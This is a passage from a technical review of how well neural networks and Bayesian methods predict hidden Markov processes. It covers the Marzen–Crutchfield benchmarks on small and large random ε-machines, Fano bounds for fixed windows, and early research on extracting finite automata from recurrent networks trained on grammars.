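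Randomness has a limited effect for a different reason. Marzen and Crutchfield give the example of a coin so nearly fair that its bias is hard to detect. Guessing wrongly which side is favoured lowers accuracy only slightly. If one side comes up 51 per cent of the time, always betting on the other side falls only 4 per cent short of the optimum.

### The comparison with Bayesian structural inference

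The strongest claim in both versions is that an existing method would have predicted these processes optimally from far less data. Strelioff and Crutchfield introduced that method in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*. It starts from a list of candidate automata and calculates the probability of each, given the data.

For each candidate and each possible starting state, the method follows the observed symbols through the automaton. Because the candidates are unifilar, there is at most one path to follow. If the data require a missing transition, that starting state is impossible. Otherwise the method counts how often the path used each transition. When a state emitted 0 on n₀ visits and 1 on n₁ visits, and all values of its emission probability were equally likely beforehand, it contributes the factor

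n₀! n₁! / (n₀ + n₁ + 1)!

to the probability of the data. States with only one transition contribute a factor of 1. The method multiplies these factors, averages over the starting states, and combines the result with a prior that favours small automata. In Strelioff and Crutchfield's main tests, each additional state made a candidate e⁴, or about 55, times less probable in advance.

The candidates were all 36,660 automata with up to five states. On data from the Even Process, the correct structure became the most probable after 32 symbols, when its probability was 94 per cent, rising to 99.4 per cent after 64. Inference took slightly longer for the Golden Mean Process, where the probability of the correct structure was 79 per cent after 64 symbols and 99.7 per cent after 128.

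Marzen and Crutchfield cite this work when they say that the method finds the correct automaton "essentially 100% of the time" with orders of magnitude less data, but they did not run it on their own test series. The earlier paper tested the method on three processes, with essentially one data series each. Only two of the three were on the candidate list, and both have two states, whereas nearly all the automata in the later study have four.

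Larger automata may need much more data. Strelioff and Crutchfield chose their prior to favour one or two states for short series and allow larger automata after a few thousand symbols, which is about the length of Marzen and Crutchfield's training series. Under this prior, two extra states make a candidate about 3,000 times less probable. A four-state automaton that predicts better than a two-state one by 0.01 nats per symbol needs about 800 symbols to overcome this penalty, or far fewer if the data contain a string that the two-state automaton cannot produce. The method might well beat the networks on most of the 798 automata, but it could save much less data than the two-state examples suggest.

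The method also uses prior information that the networks lack. The test processes come from the same list as its candidates, so the correct structure is always available, and the method has to select it and estimate a few probabilities. A network has to learn suitable weights without the information that the source is a small automaton.

This knowledge can mislead when the true process is not on the list. Suppose noise flipped one in a hundred symbols of the Even Process, making every string possible. A long enough series would then rule out every candidate with more than one state, since each forbids some string, and leave only the biased coin. A predictor that uses a window of recent symbols would lose much less accuracy. Strelioff and Crutchfield noted this restriction and planned to remove it with a wider set of candidates.

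Marzen and Crutchfield limit their recommendation to series with a finite or approximately finite number of causal states. The Simple Nonunifilar Source, the third process in the earlier paper, is an example of the approximate case. With 131,072 symbols, no structure had a probability above 9 per cent, and five five-state automata were almost equally probable. But the estimated entropy rate had converged to the true value, so a finite automaton can predict this source well even though it has the wrong states.

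Search time is also a limit. Scoring the 36,660 candidates on the full series took 0.6 to 1.6 hours with unoptimised code on one processor, and the list grows to about two billion automata at eight states. A researcher with good guesses about the structure could still compare a few much larger candidates.

### What 2,500 training symbols can show

A regression on ten symbols has 11 trainable parameters, a reservoir with 61 nodes has 62, and an LSTM with 121 nodes has nearly 60,000. The reservoirs' low shortfall in 2022, after training on only 2,500 symbols, is good evidence that fixed random weights are a sensible choice when data are scarce, but it does not show that reservoirs would stay ahead with more data.

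A series of 2,500 symbols is also too short to distinguish a network that tracks parity from one that relies on a window of recent symbols. The longest run of 1s in a series of this length from the Even Process is usually only 12 or 14 symbols, so a network with a somewhat longer window would make nearly the same guesses as one that tracks parity, in both training and testing.

Marzen and Crutchfield remark that machine learning seems better at classifying handwritten digits than at predicting some simple automata, but the standard digit collection has 60,000 labelled training images. Hahn and Futrell's LSTMs, trained on 3 million sequences, mostly did well on the Even Process. Their networks had a different design and objective, so this is not a replication, but it suggests that too little data or faulty training explains the failures of Marzen and Crutchfield's LSTMs better than a limit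 of the architecture does.

A direct replication would repeat the 2022 tests with longer series and report the rate of every network. In a related experiment, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, 2024) trained recurrent networks and transformers on strings from probabilistic finite automata and varied both the automata and the size of the networks' hidden states. The average length of the strings and the rank of the automaton strongly predicted how well both kinds of network learned.

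Each state has a vector of logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) for the next symbol, and the rank is the number of these vectors that are linearly independent. The rank cannot exceed the number of symbols, counting the end of a string as one, so it could hardly vary among Marzen and Crutchfield's binary automata. For processes with larger alphabets, it might explain differences that entropy rate and statistical complexity do not account for. *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* (2023), a sequel to the 2022 article, studied much larger random ε-machines.

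## Prediction tests on large random automata and long-memory processes

After their tests on small automata, Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield turned to machines with hundreds or thousands of states. With Paul Riechers, they released *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* as a preprint in March 2023 and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They derived a limit on predictors that see only the last few symbols, including the recent method of next-generation reservoir computing. They also trained four kinds of predictor on the large machines, and all of them made at least about 50 per cent more errors than necessary.

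### Random machines with hundreds of states

To build a machine, Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield start with some number of candidate states. For each state and each of the two symbols, they pick the next state uniformly at random from the candidates. They draw each state's probability of emitting a 1 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Finally, they keep only the largest set of states that can all reach one another. The machine is unifilar by construction, and since no two states are likely to share an emission probability, it is an ε-machine.

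About 80 per cent of the candidate states survive, which follows from the theory of random networks. Each state has two incoming arrows on average, so the share s of states that a large part of the network can reach satisfies s = 1 − e^(−2s), which gives s ≈ 0.797. A machine with 300 candidates therefore ends up with about 240 states. Every state allows both symbols, with different probabilities, so these processes are of the kind that the list of small automata left out.

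The entropy rate of a large machine is close to 1/2 nat, and its least possible error is close to 1/4. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is exactly 1/2, and the average probability of the less likely symbol is exactly 1/4. A machine with many states averages over many independent draws of p, so individual machines differ little. By a rough calculation, the least error for 300 candidates typically deviates from 1/4 by about 0.014.

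An observer who ignores the past sees 0s and 1s about equally often and has an uncertainty of ln 2 (0.693 nats). Knowing the past can therefore reduce this by at most 0.193 nats per symbol. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield report that a window of 15 symbols still leaves about 0.2 nats of avoidable uncertainty, so to the precision given, seeing those 15 symbols improves prediction by almost nothing.

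The reason is that the observer's belief starts out spread over all the states, so the forecast is an average of hundreds of unrelated probabilities, which is close to 1/2. The forecast sharpens only when the belief has narrowed to a few states. On average, a symbol provides at most 0.193 nats about the state in which the window began, so 15 symbols provide less than 3 nats. Identifying one of 2,400 equally likely states (roughly the number left from 3,000 candidates) takes 7.8. Different states often lead to the same next state, which removes some of the uncertainty, but evidently not enough to narrow the belief to a few states within 15 symbols.

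### Next-generation reservoir computers

Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues (2021) removed the random network from the reservoir computer in *Next Generation Reservoir Computing*. Their predictor stores the last k observations, multiplies them in pairs, and passes the observations and their products to a trained linear readout. If each observation has d numbers, the readout has 1 + dk + dk(dk + 1)/2 inputs. The design is based on a proof that this scheme is equivalent to a linear reservoir with a polynomial readout.

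The method predicted chaotic systems very well. For the Lorenz system, with d = 3 and k = 2, the readout had 28 inputs and learned from 400 data points in under 10 milliseconds. Its forecasts stayed close to the true path for about five Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e). The method needed two data points to warm up, while an ordinary reservoir may need thousands.

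In theory k should be infinite, but Gauthier and colleagues argue that small values are enough in practice. In their Lorenz forecasts, the three observed numbers are the complete state of the system, so a longer past adds little. In a hidden Markov process, however, the evidence for the state may lie far in the past.

Later work on the method mostly concerns the readout. *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) notes that results can depend heavily on the choice of nonlinear functions, and *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) notes that the number of inputs grows quickly with the number of delays. In *Infinite-dimensional next-generation reservoir computing*, Grigoryeva, Lim and Ortega (2025) made very large sets of products practical by recasting the method as kernel regression, which compares pasts instead of listing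 every product. For a given window, however, no readout can overcome the limit that Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield derive.

### The Fano bound for a fixed window

Suppose a predictor sees a window w of the last m symbols and guesses the next one, and let e(w) be the probability that the guess is wrong. The next symbol is either the guess or the other symbol, so the uncertainty about it after w is H(e(w)), where

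H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The average of this uncertainty over all windows is h(m), the uncertainty that remains when only the last m symbols are known. The curve H bends downwards, so the average of its values cannot exceed its value at the average. If P is the overall probability of error, then

h(m) ≤ H(P)

H increases from 0 to ln 2 between 0 and 1/2, so inverting the relation gives the smallest P that a given h(m) allows. This is Fano's inequality for two symbols. The argument does not depend on the readout, so it applies to every next-generation reservoir computer and to a transformer restricted to a fixed context window.

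Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield calculated h(m) for machines with 30, 300 and 3,000 candidate states by listing all possible strings, which is feasible for binary symbols. For a machine with a least error of 1/4, the inequality gives these values:

| Uncertainty given the window (nats) | Smallest error the bound allows | Excess over 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.200 | none |
| 0.562 | 0.250 | 0 per cent |
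| 0.662 | 0.375 | 50 per cent |
| 0.673 | 0.400 | 60 per cent |
| 0.693 | 0.500 | 100 per cent |

Their main result is that next-generation reservoir computers with reasonably long windows make at least about 60 per cent more errors than the optimum. In the table, this corresponds to 0.173 nats of avoidable uncertainty, close to the 0.2 reported for 15 symbols. The table also shows that the error falls steeply near pure guessing, where it can drop from 0.5 to 0.4 when the window recovers only 0.02 nats, a tenth of the information available from the past.

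The Even Process shows that the bound can be tight or loose. With a window of one symbol, the chance of error is 1/3 after either symbol, and the bound is exactly 1/3. With two symbols, the best error is still 1/3, but the chance of error ranges from 0 after 01 to 1/2 after 11. The bound then falls to 0.24, below the error of a predictor that knows the causal state.

For the random machines, a loose bound can only make the reported limit too lenient, because the excess is measured from the true optimum of about 0.25. The list of strings would also have given the exact minimum error for each window, by adding up the probabilities of the less likely continuations, and this would have been more informative than the bound.

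### What longer windows could achieve

The limit applies to short windows, and *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) shows how fast it must weaken as the window grows. The gap at window length m is h(m) minus the entropy rate. This gap never increases with m, and the gaps at all window lengths from 0 upward add up to the excess entropy E, so the gap at m cannot exceed E/m. For a hidden Markov model with n states, E is at most ln n, however slowly the model forgets its past.

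With 240 states, ln n is 5.48, so a window of 55 symbols is guaranteed to bring the gap below 0.1 nats, about half the predictive gain from knowing the past. A window of about 550 symbols is guaranteed to bring it below 0.01 nats. Short windows predict large random machines poorly, but a few hundred symbols could be enough to predict them well.

Learning to predict from a long window is difficult. The simplest method records what followed each possible window, and there are 2⁵⁵ binary windows of 55 symbols. Sharan and colleagues prove that the amount of data this method needs grows exponentially with the length of the window. They also show, under a standard type of computational hardness assumption, that for some families of hidden Markov models no efficient algorithm can do much better.

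*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) describes an efficient method for hidden Markov models in general, but its guaranteed error shrinks only as 1/log n, where n is now the length of the sequence. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires squaring the sequence length. These are worst-case results, and typical random automata may be easier to learn. But they show that a good predictor, even a small one, can exist without any practical way of finding it from data.

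### Processes with unlimited predictable information

A finite machine has finite excess entropy, so its gap eventually falls faster than 1/m. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield also consider two processes with infinite excess entropy, for which a window should remain inadequate for longer.

One is a renewal process, a series of events separated by independent random waits. In their version, a wait contains at least n quiet steps with probability 1/n. Marzen and Crutchfield (2015), in *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization*, had studied the general case, where this probability is n^(−α). They found that the excess entropy is infinite only at α = 1, where its estimate from m symbols grows as log log m, more slowly than in any earlier example. The statistical complexity is infinite for every α up to 1.

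For α = 1, the 2023 benchmark gives a lower bound on the error of 0.0001 with the whole past and 0.02 with only a short window of it. It reports this as an increase of 10⁴ per cent, but as 10⁵ per cent in the introduction. The window length is also inconsistent, given as both 5 and 11 symbols.

The increase is between two Fano bounds and does not measure actual errors. The chance of an event is zero immediately after an event and 1/(n + 1) after n ≥ 1 quiet steps, so it never exceeds one half. "No event" is therefore always a best guess, and memory cannot reduce the number of errors, as with the Simple Nonunifilar Source. Using a window does make the predicted probabilities worse, by about 0.1 nats per symbol on the benchmark's figures. The average wait between events is also infinite, so events become ever rarer, and any positive long-run error rate depends on where one cuts the process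 off.

The other process's predictable information grows as log m. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators*, give an example with five symbols. The machine walks down an endless binary tree and emits a 0 or a 1 at random at each fork. At any step it may turn back and repeat the path it took, with 2s in place of 0s and 3s in place of 1s. Between trips it usually emits some 4s. A window entirely within a return trip does not contain the symbols being copied. The probability of such a window shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, so the gap shrinks no faster than that.

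Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield take the gap to be 1/m, assume an entropy rate of 0.5 nats, and report that the excess error falls to 10 per cent only with more than 1,000 symbols. But their formula gives about 38 symbols. With the whole past, the error bound is 0.20. Raising it by 10 per cent gives 0.22, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.527 nats. This exceeds the 0.5-nat entropy rate by about 0.027, and m is the reciprocal of that gap.

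A larger constant in front of 1/m would raise the figure, but the benchmark does not give one. The five-symbol form of Fano's inequality would lower it to about 27. The slow decline is well established for this kind of process, but the figure of 1,000 is doubtful.

### The trained predictors

The trained comparison used 100 random machines with 300 candidate states each. To make it fair, Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield gave every readout 110 inputs:

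| Predictor | What it keeps of the past | Inputs to the readout | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-generation reservoir | Last 10 symbols | 10 symbols and 100 products | About 110 |
| Reservoir, polynomial readout | 10 nodes | 10 nodes and 100 products | About 110 |
| Reservoir, linear readout | 110 nodes | 110 nodes | About 110 |
| LSTM | 110 nodes | 110 nodes | About 49,000 |

The predictors have equal readouts but differ in other ways. Nearly all of the LSTM's 49,000 trained weights lie inside the network. The next-generation reservoir has only 55 distinct inputs, fewer than the table suggests, because each product of two different symbols appears twice and the square of a 0 or a 1 is the symbol itself.

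The LSTMs were the most accurate. Next-generation reservoirs were more accurate than ordinary ones, although ordinary reservoirs with polynomial readouts and many more nodes outperformed them. All the methods made at least about 50 per cent more errors than the optimum. Guessing on these machines gives an error of about 0.5, and the best possible error is about 0.25. The best trained predictors got down to about 0.375, which is roughly half of the possible improvement over guessing.

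This result seems to conflict with the mathematical limit of 60 per cent. If that limit applied to these machines with a window of ten symbols, a next-generation reservoir could not have an excess of 50 per cent. The 60 per cent figure probably comes from the machines with 3,000 candidates, whose state takes longer to identify. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield do not reconcile the two figures, but they say that the trained results nearly reach the limit.

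A large part of the next-generation reservoirs' shortfall is therefore unavoidable at that window length. There is no such proof for the LSTMs, whose state can hold information from any distance back. Their excess of about 50 per cent was observed in particular networks after particular training, and the cause could be the networks' size, the data or the training procedure.

A network of 110 nodes is not obviously too small for a machine with 240 states. By Horne and Hush's result, implementing such a machine takes on the order of √240, or about 15, threshold neurons, although here the readout must also produce 240 different probabilities from the 110 nodes.

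It is harder to judge whether the networks had enough data, because the benchmark does not give the number of training symbols. There are about e¹⁵⁰⁰ ways to connect 240 states, and each symbol provides at most 0.193 nats about which machine produced it, so no method could identify the connections from fewer than about 8,000 symbols. If the networks trained on 2,500 symbols, as in the 2022 tests on small automata, even a perfect learner given the same data would have fallen short of the optimum.

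Comparing several training lengths would help separate these explanations. If the LSTMs' error kept falling towards 0.25 as the data grew, the gap would be due to limited data. If it levelled off above 0.25, and at the same value for larger networks, the training procedure would be the more likely cause. Without such tests, the benchmark shows that these LSTMs predicted poorly but doesn't support a claim about LSTMs in general.

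### Random automata and natural signals

One objection to testing on large random automata is that nobody needs to predict them. An arbitrary table links each state to the next, so recent symbols are nearly useless until an observer has seen enough of them to identify the state. Natural sequences seem to behave differently. In Hahn and Futrell's estimates for language, a small memory already gives a fair approximation. A method that fails on random automata might therefore do well on text, and next-generation reservoirs did well on the Lorenz system.

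In the journal version, the three researchers accept that large random ε-machines lack the structure of real signals, but reply that any real signal has its own ε-machine, so one could build test machines with realistic structure and calibrate in the same way. They say the approach also extends to signals whose statistics change over time. They also address the related objection that small networks are bound to fail on processes with such long memory, arguing that a network with N nodes could store N features that reach much further back instead of the last N symbols.

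The second answer is sound, since a single node can track the Even Process. The first is correct in principle but hard to apply, because building the ε-machine of English text would require probabilities that nobody knows. A researcher could instead fit a machine to text and generate test data from it. The optimum would be exact for the fitted machine, but it would indicate how close a network comes to optimal prediction of real text only to the extent that the machine resembled the text.

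## Early experiments on the hidden states of networks trained on grammars

*Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) reports the experiment that prompted Marzen and Crutchfield's tests. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next letter of strings from a small grammar, then compared the values of its hidden nodes with the states of the grammar. The values matched the states closely when the network had few nodes, and much less closely when it had more. Other researchers soon began to extract whole automata from trained networks, which led to a dispute over whether such automata describe the network or only the way a researcher has divided up its states.

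### The Reber grammar

The psychologist Arthur Reber had used the grammar in experiments on how people learn artificial languages. Every string starts in state 0 and ends in state 5. In between, each state offers two transitions, each with probability 1/2 and each emitting a letter:

| State | One transition | The other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T, to state 1 | P, to state 2 |
| 1 | S, back to state 1 | X, to state 3 |
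| 2 | T, back to state 2 | V, to state 4 |
| 3 | X, to state 2 | S, to state 5 |
| 4 | P, to state 3 | V, to state 5 |

The string TXS, for example, passes through states 1, 3 and 5. Each of the five letters appears on two transitions, so the current letter alone does not identify the state.

Joining the strings end to end, with an end marker between them, turns the grammar into an ε-machine whose six states are causal states. Its statistical complexity is 2.52 bits and its entropy rate is 0.86 bits per symbol. States 1 and 3 give the same probabilities for the next letter, S or X, and differ only in what can follow that letter.

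The last two symbols, counting the marker that begins each string, always determine the grammar's state, so a network that retains only those two symbols could predict these strings perfectly. For the Even Process, no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to determine the state.

Cleeremans and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden nodes on 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters. After each letter, the training algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction. It treated the network's previous state as a fixed input, so it did not propagate errors back through earlier steps.

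In the tests, a letter counted as predicted if its output exceeded 0.3. By this criterion, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical test strings. Of 70,000 random strings, it accepted the 0.3 per cent that were grammatical and rejected the rest. On strings of more than 100 letters, it predicted exactly the permitted letters at every step.

These tests show that the network had learned which letters can follow, but they give less evidence that it had learned the probabilities of those letters. In an example from the longer study, *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), the outputs for T and P at the start of a string were 0.53 and 0.38, although both letters have probability 0.5. The very long strings are also a weaker test than they seem, because remembering the last two letters is enough for a string of any length.

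### Clusters for states and clusters for paths

To find out how the network distinguished two occurrences of the same letter, Cleeremans and colleagues recorded the values of the hidden nodes after each letter and grouped similar patterns into a tree. The main branches matched the states of the grammar. For example, patterns for state 5 lay together whether the last letter was S or V. Within a branch, patterns lay closer together if their strings had followed the same path, so the patterns for strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate groups within state 5.

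Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call this close match an exception. A network with 15 hidden nodes passed the same tests after only 20,000 training strings, but only states 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The patterns for states 1, 2 and 3 were divided according to the last transition. Counting state 4 overstates the match, because only one transition leads into it and its patterns could not be divided this way. Of the four states that a string can enter by more than one transition, only state 5 had a single cluster.

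Splitting a state does not harm prediction, so training without a penalty on memory does not push a network to undo a split. Three nodes leave little room for redundant patterns, so a network's small size may have a similar effect to such a penalty. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attribute the path information to the recurrent connections themselves, because they also found some of it in untrained networks.

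Merging the patterns for different states harms a network's predictions. Some of the three-node networks, depending on their initial weights and training strings, developed almost identical patterns for states 1 and 3. The merged pattern gives correct probabilities for the next letter in both states. But if that letter is X, the network again arrives at nearly the same pattern from either state, although it should now predict S or X if it was in state 1 and T or V if it was in state 3. These networks therefore could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second.

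If the strings have a maximum length, predicting the next letter requires information about the path. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-node network on 21 of the 43 strings that have three to eight letters. After TSSXXV, a string can end in V or in PS, and the network's outputs for P and V were 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, there is room for only one more letter, which must be V, and the outputs were 0.02 and 0.97. The two sequences differ by a single S five letters back. On the other 22 strings, the network predicted a wrong letter in 10 of 165 cases and missed a permitted one in another 10.

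To follow the order in which a network learns, they also paused training on all 43 strings after every 50 passes through the data and compared the outputs with the letter probabilities given the last 0 to 6 letters. Before training, plain letter frequencies fit best. After 50 and 100 passes, the probabilities given only the current letter fit best, followed later in training by those given the last two, three, four and then five letters. The fit to six letters was still improving late in training. Because the network used progressively longer windows, a researcher who stopped early could mistake its memory of the last few letters for the states of the grammar.

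### Embedded grammars

Cleeremans and colleagues next tried a grammar in which each string begins and ends with the same letter, T or P, with a string from a version of the Reber grammar in between. They compared this to verb agreement in English, where "the dog that chased the cat" needs a singular verb and "the dogs that chased the cat" needs a plural one.

Each state of the embedded part now corresponds to two causal states, one for each first letter. If the probabilities inside the embedded part are the same in both cases, the two causal states give the same predictions until the last letter. A training algorithm that goes back at most one step tends to make their hidden patterns alike, because they require the same output. States 1 and 3 of the original grammar present the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

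After training on 2.4 million letters, a 15-node network predicted both final letters about equally, regardless of the first letter. When the first letter slightly changed the probabilities inside the embedded part, the network predicted the correct final letter in 66.9 per cent of strings and the wrong one in 11.3 per cent, and was undecided in the rest. Accuracy fell to chance when the embedded part had seven letters.

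The 1991 study reports much better results, 75 per cent correct for equal probabilities and 100 per cent for unequal ones. Its strings were somewhat shorter, and its training was longer, at 900,000 strings or nearly 6 million letters. In both studies the test strings came from the version with equal probabilities, so the network could not infer the first letter from the embedded part and had to retain it through that part.

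Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also trained networks of 7 to 120 nodes on pairs of strings such as PSSSP and TSSST. More nodes helped, but at every network size the training time grew exponentially with the number of letters between the first and last. The first letter leaves a trace in the network's state, but training has to preserve and amplify that trace before the network's dynamics erase it.

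### Pollack's fractal state sets

In *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack (1991) trained second-order networks to accept or reject whole binary strings. One network learned to accept strings with an odd number of 1s from examples of up to five symbols. It separated the training strings it should accept from those it should reject long before it could handle longer strings. Up to the 84th pass through the data, long runs of 1s all led to the same output. From the 85th pass, the output alternated between two values with each additional 1, however long the run, and further training quickly widened the gap between the values. The single tanh node for the Even Process changes in the same way when its weight w rises above 1.

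Pollack then used seven small sets of accepted and rejected strings that Masaru Tomita had published in 1982. Tomita had chosen each set with a regular language in mind, a set of strings that some finite automaton recognizes. None of Pollack's seven networks matched the smallest automaton for its language. Even the network for strings of only 1s accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s.

Pollack fed each network every string of up to ten symbols and plotted the resulting internal states as points in a cube. For some languages the points formed a few clumps, as he had expected, but for three others they spread out into intricate shapes. For one of the three, he counted the distinct states on finer and finer grids, and the number kept growing. He estimated the dimension of this set at 1.4, between those of a curve and a surface, and concluded that such networks are in theory machines with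 infinitely many states.

The task did not require this, because an automaton with five states recognizes the language. Each string in the language is a run of 0s, a run of 1s, another run of 0s and another run of 1s, any of which may be empty. Pollack explains the shapes by comparing his networks to iterated function systems, which produce fractals by repeatedly applying a few simple maps in random order. Untrained contracting networks also have fractal state sets, so such a set is not in itself evidence of learning. Pollack did not compare his trained networks with untrained ones.

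*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) points out that networks of this kind can learn languages that no finite automaton recognizes, and that fitting the training data with such a language may be simpler for a small network than fitting it with a regular one. A finite automaton extracted from the network would then describe it incorrectly, even if the network had classified every training string correctly.

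### Extracting an automaton by dividing the state space

In 1992 Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a procedure that turns a trained network into an automaton:

1. Divide the range of each node into q equal parts. With N nodes, this gives qᴺ cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's starting state the first state of the automaton.
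3. From that starting state, feed the network each possible symbol and note the cell in which it lands. A cell not seen before becomes a new state of the automaton, and the search continues from there. If the search has already visited the cell, draw the transition and stop.
4. When no new cells appear, merge all states of the automaton that give the same outputs for every continuation.

The tanh node with w = 2, which tracks the Even Process, makes a simple example. The range from −1 to 1 is divided into 50 cells of width 0.04, and the node starts at −0.968, where a long run of 0s leaves it. The output to be reproduced is whether a 0 can come next. The search finds three cells:

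| Cell | Value when first reached | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (−1 to −0.96) | −0.968 | −0.968, cell a | 0.959, cell b |
| b (0.92 to 0.96) | 0.959 | −1.000, cell a | −0.958, cell c |
| c (−0.96 to −0.92) | −0.958 | −0.970, cell a | 0.958, cell b |

Cells a and c have the same output and the same transitions, so the last step merges them into causal state A. Cell b is causal state B. With q = 2, the search finds the two states directly, one for each sign.

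Giles and colleagues tested the procedure on a randomly generated automaton with ten states, which they did not look at beforehand. They trained second-order networks with 6 or 10 nodes to classify the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the four training runs succeeded. Different values of q gave different automata, many with more than 100 states, but the same ten-state automaton appeared for q = 2 in a 10-node network and for q = 2, 3 and 4 in the 6-node network. They chose it because it was the smallest and most frequent result, and it was correct.

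The networks usually misclassified less than 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted automaton made no errors. This is useful for someone who wants the automaton, but it also means the automaton does not describe the network accurately.

The tanh node shows how this can happen. With w = 0.9, it loses information about parity during long runs of 1s, and after twenty 1s its state is within 0.06 of zero. Yet with q = 2 the procedure extracts the same two-state automaton as before, because each 1 still reverses the sign of the state. The search stops as soon as it returns to a known cell, so it never follows the state as it shrinks towards zero.

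Omlin and Giles (1996) later studied the quality of extracted rules and found that their algorithm could extract different automata. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also extracted an automaton from networks trained with the complete gradient, which carries errors back to earlier steps. With enough examples, their networks classified strings of any length correctly.

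### Kolen's objection

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) argued that extraction can produce finite automata that exist only in the researcher's description. One reason is that the network may be chaotic. Kolen ran a three-node tanh network from a thousand starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By step 17 some of the points gave a different output from others, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits. However finely the state space is divided into cells, a chaotic network eventually carries states from the same cell to different cells. The extracted machine then appears to move at random, although the network is deterministic.

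His other argument concerns the choice of cells. Kolen imagines a point moving around a circle at constant speed and an observer who records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The sequences from many such points, moving at different speeds, form a language that requires a more powerful grammar than any finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a language that requires an even more powerful grammar.

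A map from Kolen's list of examples shows this more directly. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. If an observer records only whether the number is above or below one half, the record is a sequence of fair coin tosses, with one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero. If the observer instead records which third of the range the number is in, the record has three causal states and a statistical complexity of 1.58 bits. The entropy rate is 1 bit per symbol in both cases.

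How far this applies to trained networks depends on who chooses the outputs. The observer invents them for the moving point, but a network's training task determines them, as accept or reject decisions or as probabilities for the next symbol. Kolen himself treats two states as the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, citing Crutchfield and Young's 1989 work as a model. Once the outputs are fixed, this definition leaves the observer no choice about how to group the states.

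Kolen's objection is therefore strong against grouping network states by distance but weaker against grouping them by future behaviour. Giles and colleagues do use future behaviour in their last step, but only after the grid has put states into the same cell. Kolen also grants that his objection doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants an automaton and will discard the network.

### Casey's theorem

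Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, identified conditions under which the correspondence between a network and an automaton must be real. According to the book chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN is short for discrete-time recurrent neural network), the theorem is that if a network robustly performs the computation of a finite automaton, its state space must contain separate closed regions with non-empty interiors, one for each state of the automaton. From any point in a region, the network gives the same outputs as the automaton from the corresponding state.

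The reason is easiest to see for noise that shifts each node by at most ε at every step. Each state of the smallest automaton has a corresponding set of network states from which the network answers correctly on every continuation under any such noise. These sets cannot overlap, because any two states of the smallest automaton require different answers to some continuation. Each set also has a minimum width, because the noise can move the network anywhere within ε of its noise-free state, so only finitely many sets fit into a bounded space. A single tanh node with ε = 0.1 has room for at most 11.

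The two nodes that extraction could not distinguish also respond differently to noise. With w = 2, the node tracks parity indefinitely if the noise at each step is at most about 0.26, but with w = 0.9, any amount of noise can eventually reverse the sign during a long run of 1s. A researcher could therefore test an extracted automaton by disturbing the network and checking whether it returns to the same region.

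Which languages a noisy network can recognize depends on the kind of noise. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize many regular languages, because such noise can occasionally move the network from any state to almost any other. Casey had also stated a corollary that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, he withdrew its original proof, which had relied on more than was in the theorem's statement.

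Experiments suggest that training can produce the regions that the theorem requires. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can become true finite automata after long enough training, because their states settle near attractors. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes simple tanh networks trained with noise added to each node's input. The noise improved generalization and led to stable clusters that matched the states of an automaton. The networks returned to these clusters after small disturbances. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, built the clustering into the network and adapted it during training.

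### From recognizing strings to predicting probabilities

Casey's theorem does not apply directly to a network that predicts a hidden Markov process. The theorem assumes that the network classifies every string correctly, but a predictor is scored by its average error, which rare strings barely affect. For example, a network that uses only the last 20 symbols of the Even Process has no separate region of hidden states for odd parity once a run of 1s fills that window, but its average error is tiny because such runs are rare.

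Prediction errors also vary in size, whereas a string is either in a language or not. Confusing two states of a language's smallest automaton therefore always produces a wrong answer on some string, but confusing two causal states may change a probability only slightly. In the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the probability of a 0 after ten 1s differs from the probability after eleven by less than 0.004. This source has infinitely many causal states, and a noisy network has room for only finitely many separate regions, but the network can still predict well by letting the states for long runs of 1s overlap.

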